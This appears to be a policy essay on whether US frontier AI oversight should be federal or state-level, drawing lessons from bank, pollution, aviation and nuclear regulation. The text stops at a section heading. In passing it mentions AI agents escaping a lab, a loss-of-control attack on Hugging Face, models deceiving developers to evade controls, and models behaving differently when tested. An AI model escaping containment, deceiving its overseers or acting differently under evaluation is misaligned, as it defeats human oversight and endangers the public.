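In November 2014 the European Central Bank (ECB) took over direct supervision of roughly 130 large banks in the euro area, while national authorities kept the smaller ones. *Supranational Supervision* (Haselmann, Singla and Vig, 2022) studied 43 German banks, of which 29 moved to the ECB and 14 stayed under national supervision. All 43 used their own statistical models to estimate how risky their loans were, and a supervisor had to approve those models. This arrangement is closer to frontier AI than an ordinary inspection is, because AI developers also test and assess their own models.

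A bank's estimate feeds into a "risk weight", which determines how much capital it must hold against a loan. At a weight of 50%, a €100 million loan counts as €50 million, so a 10.5% capital requirement means holding €5.25 million. Haselmann and colleagues looked at companies that borrowed from both a bank that moved to ECB supervision and one that did not. After the change, the banks under the ECB raised their risk weights on the same company by about seven percentage points more than the others did. In the example, that would raise the required capital to about €6 million. Actual losses on the loans did not change, so the increase was not due to riskier lending.

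The banks that moved to ECB supervision were larger, which could have distorted the comparison, so Haselmann and colleagues also compared large banks with one another. The ECB supervises each bank through a team of its own staff and national officials, and the mix depends partly on where the bank has subsidiaries. Among banks of similar size and complexity, those with fewer local officials on their teams reported higher risk weights. This makes it more likely that the change of supervisor, rather than bank size, explains the main result.

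Before the ECB took over supervision in 2014, larger banks reported risk weights about eight points lower than smaller banks did for the same borrower, although they lost slightly more on those loans. The gap in risk weights then disappeared. German supervisors had not favoured banks with heavy losses, which they might have done to protect the local economy. Haselmann and colleagues take this as a sign of self-interest, since large banks can offer supervisors better jobs and spend more on lobbying. Agarwal and colleagues also found that American state examiners were softer on larger banks, but they point out that such banks employ more people and are harder to understand. Leniency towards large banks could therefore reflect either capture or concern for jobs, and neither study has direct evidence of lobbying.

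The ECB seems to have lost some information by supervising banks evenly. One score measures how well a bank's model ranks borrowers by their chance of default, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.52 to 0.58 at the banks that stayed with German supervisors, but fell from 0.63 to 0.61 at the largest banks under the ECB. The fall was small, and those banks' models were still better, but they missed the improvement that the others made. The ECB had also underestimated its workload, and four months after it started, its supervisors asked for 117 more permanent staff.

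Centralising AI supervision now would lose less local expertise than moving bank supervision to the ECB did, because national supervisors had known their banks for decades and neither California nor Washington knows frontier developers that well. The staffing problem could easily be worse, however, because the regulator would compete with developers for the same people.

Moving only the large banks to ECB supervision also shifted risk to the banks that stayed under local supervision. Banks under the ECB cut their lending to a given company by about 10% relative to locally supervised banks, and they cut most for risky borrowers. Almost all the risky corporate bonds in the sample ended up with the locally supervised banks. Haselmann and colleagues note that this might be acceptable, since a small bank is easier to wind up than a large one. If a central AI regulator covered only developers that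 spend more than some amount on training, risky work could likewise move to smaller companies. That would be harder to accept, because an agent that escapes from a small company can do as much damage as one that escapes from a large one.

### Do local regulators export harm?

Rivers allow a direct test of whether officials neglect people outside their jurisdiction, because they carry pollution in only one direction. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, the US government sets standards for polluters but can authorise a state to issue and enforce permits. States took on this role at different times. *Transboundary spillovers and decentralization of environmental policies* (Sigman, 2005) uses measurements from 501 monitoring stations between 1973 and 1995 to examine how water quality in the downstream state changed when the upstream state took on this role.

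Water quality was about 4% lower downstream of a state that controlled its own programme. Sigman compared readings from the same station at different times, so permanent features of a place, such as a nearby city, cannot explain the result. She put the annual cost to people downstream at $17 million in 1983, which is small for a national programme. On rivers that form a border between two states, the effect was larger, at 6%, but it did not hold up in every version of the analysis.

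The states in this study were already subject to federal standards, but they could still pollute their neighbours because they wrote the detailed permits and, by 1995, carried out 81% of inspections. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could take back a state's programme, but one of its regional offices called this unrealistic even when Arkansas refused to impose certain federal limits. A federal minimum standard for AI could fail in the same way if the state where the developers are based did all the enforcement.

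Lipscomb and Mobarak (2017), in *Decentralization and Pollution Spillovers*, ran a finer test in Brazil by tracking river pollution as counties split. The number of counties grew from 3,991 in 1980 to 5,507 in 2000, so a stretch of river that had been in the middle of a county could end up next to a border. According to *Is there an economic payoff from creating new local governments?* (2026), generous federal subsidies encouraged many of the splits until a constitutional amendment in 1996 almost ended the splitting.

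Lipscomb and Mobarak used 5,989 measurements from pairs of stations in all eight of Brazil's major river basins. They measured pollution by the amount of oxygen that microbes need to break down the waste in the water. Pollution rose by 1.5% to 3% for each kilometre closer to the point where a river left the county, and by 3% for each extra border that a county split placed between two stations. Satellite images of lights at night suggest that this happened because counties let more people settle near the river at the downstream end, where the water would soon carry their sewage into the next county.

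Counties that split may have been changing in other ways, such as growing faster. Lipscomb and Mobarak dealt with this by comparing splits that moved a border far with splits that moved it only a little, and found no such pattern in the years before a split. They also found weaker border effects where neighbouring counties could negotiate more easily, for example through a committee for the whole river basin. Some of the harm can therefore be avoided without transferring authority.

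Evidence from mergers points the same way. *The environmental and economic consequences of internalizing border spillovers*, a seminar abstract from EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, describes more than 3,000 mergers of Chinese townships between 2002 and 2008. When a merger moved a polluting firm from the edge of a township to its interior, the firm received smaller subsidies and paid higher taxes. Land prices near the old border rose. *Local Environmental Quality and Inter-jurisdictional Spillovers*, by Hatfield and Kosec, finds dirtier air in US metropolitan areas with more local governments and estimates that the extra pollution reduced house prices by at least 3%. The evidence is less secure for rivers that cross national borders. *International Spillovers and Water Quality in Rivers* finds signs of the same behaviour, but its estimates depend on how the analysis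 treats differences between countries.

These studies, from several countries, support the claim that governments neglect outsiders, but the size of the effect is a weaker guide to AI. A county that pollutes its river also harms its own residents, who live along most of it. Little of the harm from an escaped AI agent would fall on the state that hosts the laboratory, so the neglect should be greater for AI. Pollution is also continuous and easy to measure, so officials downstream know what to complain about.

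A central regulator may also neglect harm that crosses borders, since having authority on both sides of a border does not commit it to using that authority. In 2020 the EPA and the US Army Corps of Engineers, which had authority in every state, replaced a 2015 rule defining which waterways federal law protects. *A water rule that turns a blind eye to transboundary pollution* (2021), in the journal Science, criticises the agencies for departing from precedent to support deregulation.

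### The race to the bottom

Exporting pollution is different from a race to the bottom, in which states weaken their rules to attract industry until all of them have weaker rules than they want. In *Rehabilitating Interstate Competition* (1992), the law professor Richard Revesz disputed the common assumption that such a race is inevitable.

Suppose a factory would bring a state $10 million in wages and taxes and cause $6 million of pollution damage, all of it inside the state. The state gains $4 million by accepting the factory. If a rival state attracts it with looser rules that raise the damage to $12 million, the rival loses $2 million. A state that weighs the benefits against the damage has no reason to go below the standard that suits its own residents, and competition sends the factory where it does the least harm relative to its benefits. Revesz added that federal environmental standards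 would not stop states from competing, because they could still offer lower taxes or weaker rules on something else, such as safety at work.

Some evidence suggests that states do not weaken regulation to compete for industry. Daniel Millimet's *Assessing the Empirical Impact of Environmental Federalism* (2003) studied the years after President Ronald Reagan returned environmental powers to the states. It found little effect at first, then signs of a race to the top, with industry spending more on reducing pollution. However, Kirsten Engel reported in 1997 that state officials she surveyed worried about losing industry when they set environmental standards. In banking, more new banks set up in states with more lenient examiners, which resembles a race to the bottom, but Agarwal and colleagues do not show that any state relaxed its supervision to attract them.

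Revesz's argument applies only when the damage stays in the state that accepts it. He treated cross-border pollution as a separate and valid reason for federal action. If 99% of the $12 million in damage fell elsewhere, the rival state would weigh only $120,000 of damage against $10 million of benefits, and would accept. Frontier AI is much closer to this cross-border case, so the argument for centralising AI rules does not depend on a race between states.

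Revesz also doubted that federal law controlled spillovers well. In *Federalism and Interstate Environmental Externalities* (1996), he pointed out that the Clean Air Act limited pollution in the air near the ground. A power station could help its own state meet the limits by building a taller chimney, which sent the smoke to the next state. The United States had two chimneys over 500 feet in 1970 and more than 180 by 1985. The federal rule measured the wrong thing and gave states a new reason to export pollution. An AI rule could make a similar mistake if it counted only incidents involving a model's paying customers, because a developer might then protect its customers and neglect everyone else.

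### When a federal ceiling removes stricter state rules

Starting with North Carolina in 1999, many American states passed laws against predatory lending, meaning mortgages on terms that trap or mislead the borrower. In January 2004 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, exempted those banks from most such laws. State-chartered banks and independent mortgage companies still had to obey them. The federal government did not replace the state laws with equally detailed protections, so the exemption largely capped state regulation of national banks without setting much of a federal minimum.

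In *Partial Deregulation and Competition* (2019), Marco Di Maggio, Amir Kermani and Sanket Korgaonkar estimated the effect on risky mortgages. They compared national banks in states with and without predatory-lending laws, before and after the exemption. Banks in states without such laws gained nothing from the exemption, so their lending shows what would have happened anyway. In states with these laws, national banks made many more loans with prepayment penalties after the exemption. These fees for paying off a mortgage early make it expensive to get out of a loan when its interest rate jumps.

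The exemption also put pressure on lenders it did not cover to take more risk. In counties where national banks had a large share of the market, their competitors began to offer more loans with risky features that the state laws had not restricted. Frontier developers, who already hurry to keep up with one another, might react the same way if a federal rule exempted some of them from state safety laws.

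Blaming the exemption for the financial crisis would go too far, because the study measures only mortgage terms and independent companies outside the OCC's control made many of the worst loans. The OCC could also argue that banks operating across the country needed a single set of rules. However, its incentives were not neutral, because it is funded by fees from the banks it charters and benefits when banks choose a national charter. JPMorgan Chase, one of the largest banks, returned to a national charter in 2004, although the timing alone does not show why.

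In 2010, after the crash, Congress narrowed the exemption and let states go beyond the new federal consumer rules. This case applies only partly to AI, because the borrowers whom the state laws protected were mostly the state's own voters. A containment law mainly protects people outside the state, so there may be fewer good state rules for a federal ceiling to remove.

### When the regulator relies on the firm

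The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new American airliners, but for decades the law has allowed it to delegate much of the work to the manufacturer. People on Boeing's payroll approved many features of its aircraft on the FAA's behalf. The advantage of this arrangement is that Boeing's engineers know more about a Boeing aircraft than any official could.

The 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017, included software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on a single sensor, so a fault there could trigger it repeatedly. Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development, and key FAA officials did not fully understand the change. The FAA also agreed to Boeing's request to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing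 346 people.

The US House transportation committee's final report, in September 2020, blamed the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes on Boeing's design assumptions, Boeing's concealment of information and the FAA's weak oversight. It found cases in which Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf knew of a problem and did not tell the agency. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that without a fix the aircraft could suffer more than 15 further fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

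This was one failure in a system that had otherwise worked very well. No American airliner had crashed with heavy loss of life since February 2009, and the FAA had delegated work throughout that time. Delegation is therefore hard to condemn outright. It seems to become dangerous when the firm is under commercial pressure and the regulator can no longer tell which of the firm's judgements need checking. In December 2020 Congress responded by keeping the system of delegation but giving the FAA more control over which company employees could act on its behalf.

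Other countries had largely relied on the FAA's approval, so its mistake affected airlines around the world. After the second crash, those countries stopped relying on the FAA. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European Union on 12 March, and the United States on 13 March. A single world regulator would have avoided duplicated work, but nobody could have acted before it did. Few of the dead were American, which may have made it easier for the FAA to delay, though the FAA said at the time that it was waiting for data.

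A frontier AI regulator would depend on firms' expertise at least as heavily as the FAA does. It would also have fewer tools than the FAA, which had flight recorders, crash investigators and decades of agreed engineering standards. But Boeing is the only American maker of large airliners, which gives the government a reason to protect it. There are several frontier AI developers, so a regulator could ask one company's experts about another's claims.

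### When the regulator may give too little weight to benefits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the usual example of a regulator that became too cautious. Congress separated it from the agency that promoted nuclear power, and since 1975 its job has been to protect public health and safety. Its officials would take the blame for a meltdown, but not for the deaths from coal smoke that a reactor would have prevented if it had opened on time, because those deaths are scattered and not obviously connected to a licence.

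After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) added requirements that forced utilities to alter reactors they were already building. Even cheap alterations could be expensive if they delayed completion, because utilities had to pay interest on their loans for longer. For example, a utility that had borrowed $5 billion at 8% would owe $400 million in interest for each extra year before the reactor sold any electricity. The construction costs of American reactors rose steeply, and utilities cancelled many projects.

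Researchers disagree about how much of this the regulator caused. Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016) that costs had risen far less in some countries than in the United States and had fallen in South Korea. This shows that steep increases are not inevitable, and it is consistent with American regulation having caused those in the United States. But South Korea also built the same designs repeatedly with experienced crews, and the figures exclude interest, which accounts for much of the cost of delay.

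Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues broke down the costs in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2020). Indirect expenses, such as supervising workers on site, accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of the containment building, the heavy shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of this. Workers on recent projects were also far less productive than the industry had expected. Regulation may have caused some of the supervision and lost time, so the breakdown can't fully separate the NRC's effect from that of poor management.

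The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia show how hard it is to separate the cost of regulation from other costs. They came into service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice the original budget. The NRC had licensed them in 2012, but builders started before the detailed design was complete, and the main contractor, Westinghouse, went bankrupt in 2017. Even a precise estimate of what the rules cost would not settle whether they were too strict. That also depends on how many serious accidents they prevented, which nobody can count because such accidents are so rare.

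Politicians have concluded that the NRC was too slow. In 2024 Congress told it to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear power, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. Politicians can correct a regulator's neglect of benefits, but in this case they took almost fifty years. Frontier AI developers are in a stronger position than nuclear utilities were, because they spend heavily on lobbying and millions of people already use their products and would notice a delay. An AI regulator therefore seems less likely than the NRC to be overly cautious, unless a serious accident changes public opinion, as Three Mile Island did.

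### Which cases are most like frontier AI?

The cases differ in how far harm spreads, how many firms the regulator oversees, how easily outsiders can measure the harm, and how much the regulator depends on the firms' knowledge.

| Case | Harm outside the jurisdiction | Firms | Measuring the harm | Dependence on the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American state banks | Some, mainly when banks fail | Thousands | Good, but often late | Moderate |
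| Large euro-area banks | Substantial | About 130 | Good, but often late | High |
| River pollution | High near a border | Very many | Good and quick | Low |
| Risky mortgages | Low until defaults spread | Thousands | Good, but late | Low |
| Airliners | High | One large American maker | Crashes are rare but obvious | Very high |
| Nuclear reactors | Varies with location | Dozens of utilities | Poor for major accidents | High |
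| Frontier AI | Very high | A handful | Poor for major accidents | Very high |

The number of firms affects how easily researchers can detect bias in a supervisor, as well as the politics. In the early 2010s the FDIC was examining 4,193 state-chartered banks and the Federal Reserve 826, according to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*. With that many banks, researchers can distinguish even a small difference between supervisors from chance. They could not do a comparable study with five or six AI developers, so a biased AI supervisor could go undetected for years.

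One method from banking might still work with a handful of firms. Haselmann and colleagues compared several banks' assessments of the same borrower and found that large banks were understating risk. An AI regulator could give every developer's model the same containment test and compare the results with each developer's predictions. It could then spot, before an accident, a company whose predictions were regularly too optimistic. However, the test would have to resemble the dangers that matter, and models may behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

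The strongest studies come from the industries least like frontier AI. Studies of rivers and small banks give precise estimates because harm is frequent and there are many places or firms to compare. Aviation and nuclear power are more like AI in their rare disasters and dependence on expert firms, but the evidence for each comes from a single country and lacks a good control group. The finding that local officials neglect outsiders is therefore better supported than any prediction of how strict a central AI regulator would be.

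## Should one national regulator replace state rules?

By December 2026 three American states had passed laws on frontier AI, but Congress had passed none. Evidence from rivers and banks suggests that Congress would act first, because a state has less reason than the federal government to prevent harm that falls mostly outside its borders. Members of Congress are now debating whether a national law should replace the state laws or set a minimum that states can exceed.

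### What the state laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

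New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require an annual independent audit of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026).

These laws mostly require disclosure. SB 53 sets no minimum level of safety, so a developer could comply by publishing a lax framework and following it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends this approach as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

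The definitions also leave gaps. Under California's SB 53 as enacted, loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was hurt in the attack on Hugging Face, so OpenAI may have had no duty to report it as a loss of control. A separate category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, but it is less clear whether the attack fitted that category.

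### What Washington can do without a new law

The main federal body for testing frontier models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it in June 2025. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that Congress has never formally authorised CAISI. It can test a model if the developer agrees, but it cannot demand access or stop a release. Its budget is about $15 million a year, less than a third of what the super PAC Leading the Future spent on the midterms.

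President Trump's June 2026 order invited developers to give the government up to 30 days with their most capable models before a wider release. According to Mondaq, the order expressly creates no compulsory licence or clearance.

Markus Anderljung and colleagues had proposed a much stronger system three years earlier in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023). They argued that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unexpectedly, that developers cannot reliably prevent misuse after release, and that models can spread quickly. They wanted official processes for writing safety standards, as well as registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing. They also wanted some means of enforcement, such as a supervisory authority with power to impose penalties, or a licence to deploy or even develop a frontier model. OpenAI publicly supported licensing at the time, according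 to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. States have since enacted much of the reporting, but nobody in the United States has enacted the licensing.

### Overriding the states without replacing their rules

The first serious attempt to centralise American AI law came in 2025, when Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to a large budget bill. The bill contained no federal safety rules to replace the state laws. Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the moratorium, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

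Trump then tried something similar with an executive order on 11 December 2025, which created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money. But a president cannot cancel a state law, as Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, pointed out within days (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). His group raised the same objection in July, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a statement that federal law already overrides laws like Colorado's where the two conflict.

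Political pressure may have worked better than these legal theories. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah legislature, proposed a law much like SB 53 that also covered child safety. A House committee approved it without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May, while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing but before any court had ruled. Neither case clearly shows that pressure worked, because Utah senators may have had their own objections and Colorado's governor had disliked parts of the original law from the start. Illinois passed SB 315 despite the order.

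On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". It asked Congress to override state laws but not to create a new AI agency. By summer the administration's tone had changed. Charlie Bullock of the research institute LawAI dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had unprecedented cyber abilities. He says senior officials who had dismissed the security risks for months began to discuss balancing innovation with safety.

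### From the Great American AI Act to a federal floor

On 4 June, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have replaced state duties with federal ones. Large frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans, report incidents, undergo audits and hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government to check them. CAISI would have run the system with $100 million a year. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate the development of AI models for three years. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) describes the three-year limit as a way to force Congress to revisit the subject.

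Trade associations for software and technology companies supported the draft, while the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, and several consumer groups objected to its pre-emption clause. The Democratic leaders of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, warned that technology companies would use the clause in court against other state laws.

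Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the proposal and introduced it on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duty:

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | A model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish reports on new models and report incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, with a yearly audit |
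| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment |

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. The Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend work on a model, even one it used only internally, if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, with renewals. Breaking an order could cost a developer $10 million a day.

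The bill defines a catastrophe as a single incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The summary does not limit this to American victims. A verifier would judge whether a developer had reduced the risk far enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. In principle, this test could count most of the foreign harm that American politicians have no electoral reason to weigh, but an official appointed by the Commerce Secretary would write the detailed rules, and the Secretary would have the final say on emergency orders.

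*The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would also limit the federal government. No other part of the government, "including the President", could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure. The clause would have stopped officials from using export controls against Anthropic's Fable model in June if such a risk was their reason.

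The July version would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, independent auditing and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", the clause appears to cover laws already in force, since Trahan's office named SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as examples of its targets. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI and enforce general laws, so California's public nuisance lawsuit against OpenAI might survive.

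Safety groups had mixed reactions to the FRONTIER Act. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing, called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far and praised its narrower pre-emption. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the bill established the Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions but gave the office several complicated sets of rules to write.

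On 19 November, after the midterms, Trahan released a revision that made the federal law a minimum standard instead of a maximum. State laws that protect people more than the federal one would survive, and it would override weaker ones. The revision also adds corrective orders and an Office of AI Security. Politico reported that it would require audits and disclosure when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

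Another bipartisan group released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on the same day. It would require safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Its sponsors also want federal rules to set a floor, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). They have not yet published a full bill.

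| Proposal | Federal safety rules for frontier developers | State frontier laws |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | None | Frozen for ten years |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Light, with no new agency | Overridden |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports, audits, licensed verifiers | Overridden for three years |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | Overridden on three subjects |
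| Revised FRONTIER Act, November 2026 | Similar, plus corrective orders | Stricter laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Safety plans, incident reports, emergency orders | Stricter laws survive |

Neither house had voted on any of the 2026 proposals by early December. The FRONTIER Act will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a House with a Democratic majority.

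### The case for an exclusive federal rule

Obernolte and Trahan argued in *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) that AI's risks "don't stop at state lines". Developers build the most advanced systems in one state and people use them in all fifty, so Americans' protection should not depend on where they live. This externality argument is a good reason for a national minimum, but not for stopping California from going further. To justify stopping California, they relied on a second argument, that developers need one clear set of rules to invest.

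Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, added that fifty different laws could make the country fall behind China while doing little for consumers. The office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has proposed that developers report to the Department of Homeland Security and that federal law override state rules on catastrophic risk. Blackburn sponsored the amendment that removed the 2025 moratorium, so she evidently accepts pre-emption when Congress replaces state rules with a federal one.

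On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules. The company had an obvious reason to improve its reputation after the attack on Hugging Face, but it may also have been sincere. A developer that must slow down to test its models loses less if its rivals have to do the same. OpenAI's call leaves open whether states could add to the national rules, the question on which the industry has spent most of its campaign money.

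OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, objected that the blueprint's most important requirements, including risk evaluations and independent audits, depend on methods that do not exist yet. Any ambitious federal rule would have the same problem, which is a reason to let states keep their laws until the federal one works.

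### The case for a floor, and for leaving the states in charge

Supporters of a floor accept the externality argument but do not trust Congress to get the level right or keep it up to date. Celeste Maloy, the Utah Republican who co-sponsors the SAFE AI outline, says it would give companies clear rules and leave room for her own state's safeguards. A floor also has little downside if the federal standard turns out to be good, because states would have less reason to add to it.

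A federal floor, which would let states adopt more protective rules, would raise legal questions that a ceiling avoids. Suppose federal law required a confidential incident report within 72 hours, and a state required a public report within 15 days. The state report could come later but would reach more people. Someone would have to decide whether the state rule was more protective, and companies could sue over the answer for years. Congress could reduce this problem by naming an official to compare the laws one duty at a time.

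Those who favour state leadership go further and doubt that Congress will produce a worthwhile standard. The states have acted and have learned from each other. Illinois, for example, added compulsory audits within a year of SB 53. Fiefia and Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat, co-chair a national task force of state legislators trying to coordinate their AI policies, so state rules may become more uniform without a federal law. State attorneys general have also shown that they will use their powers. Fifteen demanded answers from OpenAI after the summer's incidents, and California's attorney general sued.

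States that lead have more influence if other governments copy what works. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. But relying on states leaves the country without a national minimum standard. Forty-seven states have no comparable law, so protection there depends on whether their developers also do business in one of the other three.

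### Could existing agencies do the job?

The White House framework of March would leave AI to agencies that already regulate particular industries or kinds of conduct. Medical regulators know how doctors use software and financial regulators know how banks do, and both already have legal powers and staff. A new AI agency would need years to hire people with that knowledge, and it might duplicate or interfere with existing agencies' work. Agencies can also regulate frontier developers more quickly with existing powers than with a new law. The FTC may compel AI executives to testify, for example, and Commerce used export controls within days of deciding that a model was too dangerous to release.

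Most of these agencies, however, deal with products in use, and none has a clear duty to inspect how a developer contains a model during testing, when the 2026 incidents happened. Modelling by Laufer and colleagues also suggests that a weak standard for companies using an AI model can make its developer less careful. This could happen even if a health regulator enforced its own rules perfectly.

Britain chose much the same approach in 2023. In a white paper, the government rejected a single AI regulator and asked existing regulators, such as Ofcom for communications and the Financial Conduct Authority for finance, to apply five common principles in their own fields. Critics said this left gaps between the regulators' responsibilities. The Conservative peer Chris Holmes proposed an AI Authority in a bill, but mainly to coordinate existing regulators and find those gaps. Labour promised in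 its 2024 manifesto to place binding rules on the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, but two years later it had not passed such a law. The country's AI Security Institute has tested many frontier models, but with their developers' consent.

Americans are arguing mostly about whether to move authority to the federal level and make it exclusive. Britain has no states with AI laws to override, so the argument there is about whether to create a single agency. That agency would close gaps between regulators but would do nothing about spillovers abroad. Britain has less than 1% of the world's population, so if harm fell evenly per person, an agency weighing only domestic harm would count only slightly more of the total than California does.

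### How much do fifty sets of rules cost?

The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Its chief economist expects about $561 billion of this to come from extra tax revenue as AI is adopted faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. It also covers state AI laws of every kind, and most of the 131 enacted in 2025 alone are unrelated to training frontier models, so it does not show what SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 cost.

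There seems to be no good independent measurement of that cost, but a rough estimate is possible. Suppose a developer needs 20 specialists, at $500,000 a year each, to comply with its first state law, and each further law adds $2 million a year because the developer can reuse most of its safety framework and tests. Three states' laws would then cost $14 million a year, and fifty would cost $108 million. A company that only just counted as "very large" under the FRONTIER Act would be spending about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so three states' laws would add 0.4% to its costs and fifty would add about 3%. If it could reuse nothing, fifty would cost $500 million a year, or 15%.

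Developers can reuse more of their compliance work when the laws don't conflict. A company can meet both California's 15-day deadline and New York's 72-hour one by reporting to both states within 72 hours. SB 53 also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule in place of its own. For now, the cost to the handful of very rich companies affected is probably small. The complaint about a patchwork is more convincing for a small business that uses AI in hiring or lending and faces different rules wherever it has customers, but a law covering only frontier developers would not help that business much.

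Delay could cost developers much more than paperwork. They generally release one model for the whole country, so a state that could hold up a release for testing would in effect set national policy. If California did this, the 88% of Americans who live elsewhere would wait for a model because of a rule they had no vote on. This is the best argument for a federal ceiling on state rules. It applies to powers such as the release ban that New York's legislature passed in 2025 and later dropped, but it is weak against a duty to publish a safety plan. Congress could reserve decisions about stopping or delaying models for the federal government and let states add to rules on disclosure and audits.

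### Do the state laws already bind everyone?

California, New York and Illinois have about a fifth of the American population and a quarter of its economic output. A frontier developer can hardly give up those markets, and most of the large American developers have their headquarters in California. New York's law covers models that a company develops, deploys or operates even partly in the state. Much of the country therefore already benefits from these laws. For example, anyone in Texas can read a safety framework that California makes a company publish.

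States have some freedom to pass laws that mainly affect businesses elsewhere. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the farms it affected were in other states. Courts might still strike down some state AI laws, and the Justice Department has a task force to argue that they should.

However, the threat of losing market access would not deter every developer. A developer based outside the three states would have no sales there to lose if it used a dangerous model only internally. The same is true of a foreign company that puts an open-weight model online and has no office or assets in the country. A federal law would reach the first company, but it would be nearly as hard to enforce against the second as a state law.

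State-by-state regulation can also limit the sharing of incident reports. California keeps the reports it receives confidential, so officials in other states may not learn about a near miss for months. Under the FRONTIER Act, any state attorney general could ask to receive the federal reports. A federal law could provide this access without barring stricter state rules.

### What a weak ceiling would remove

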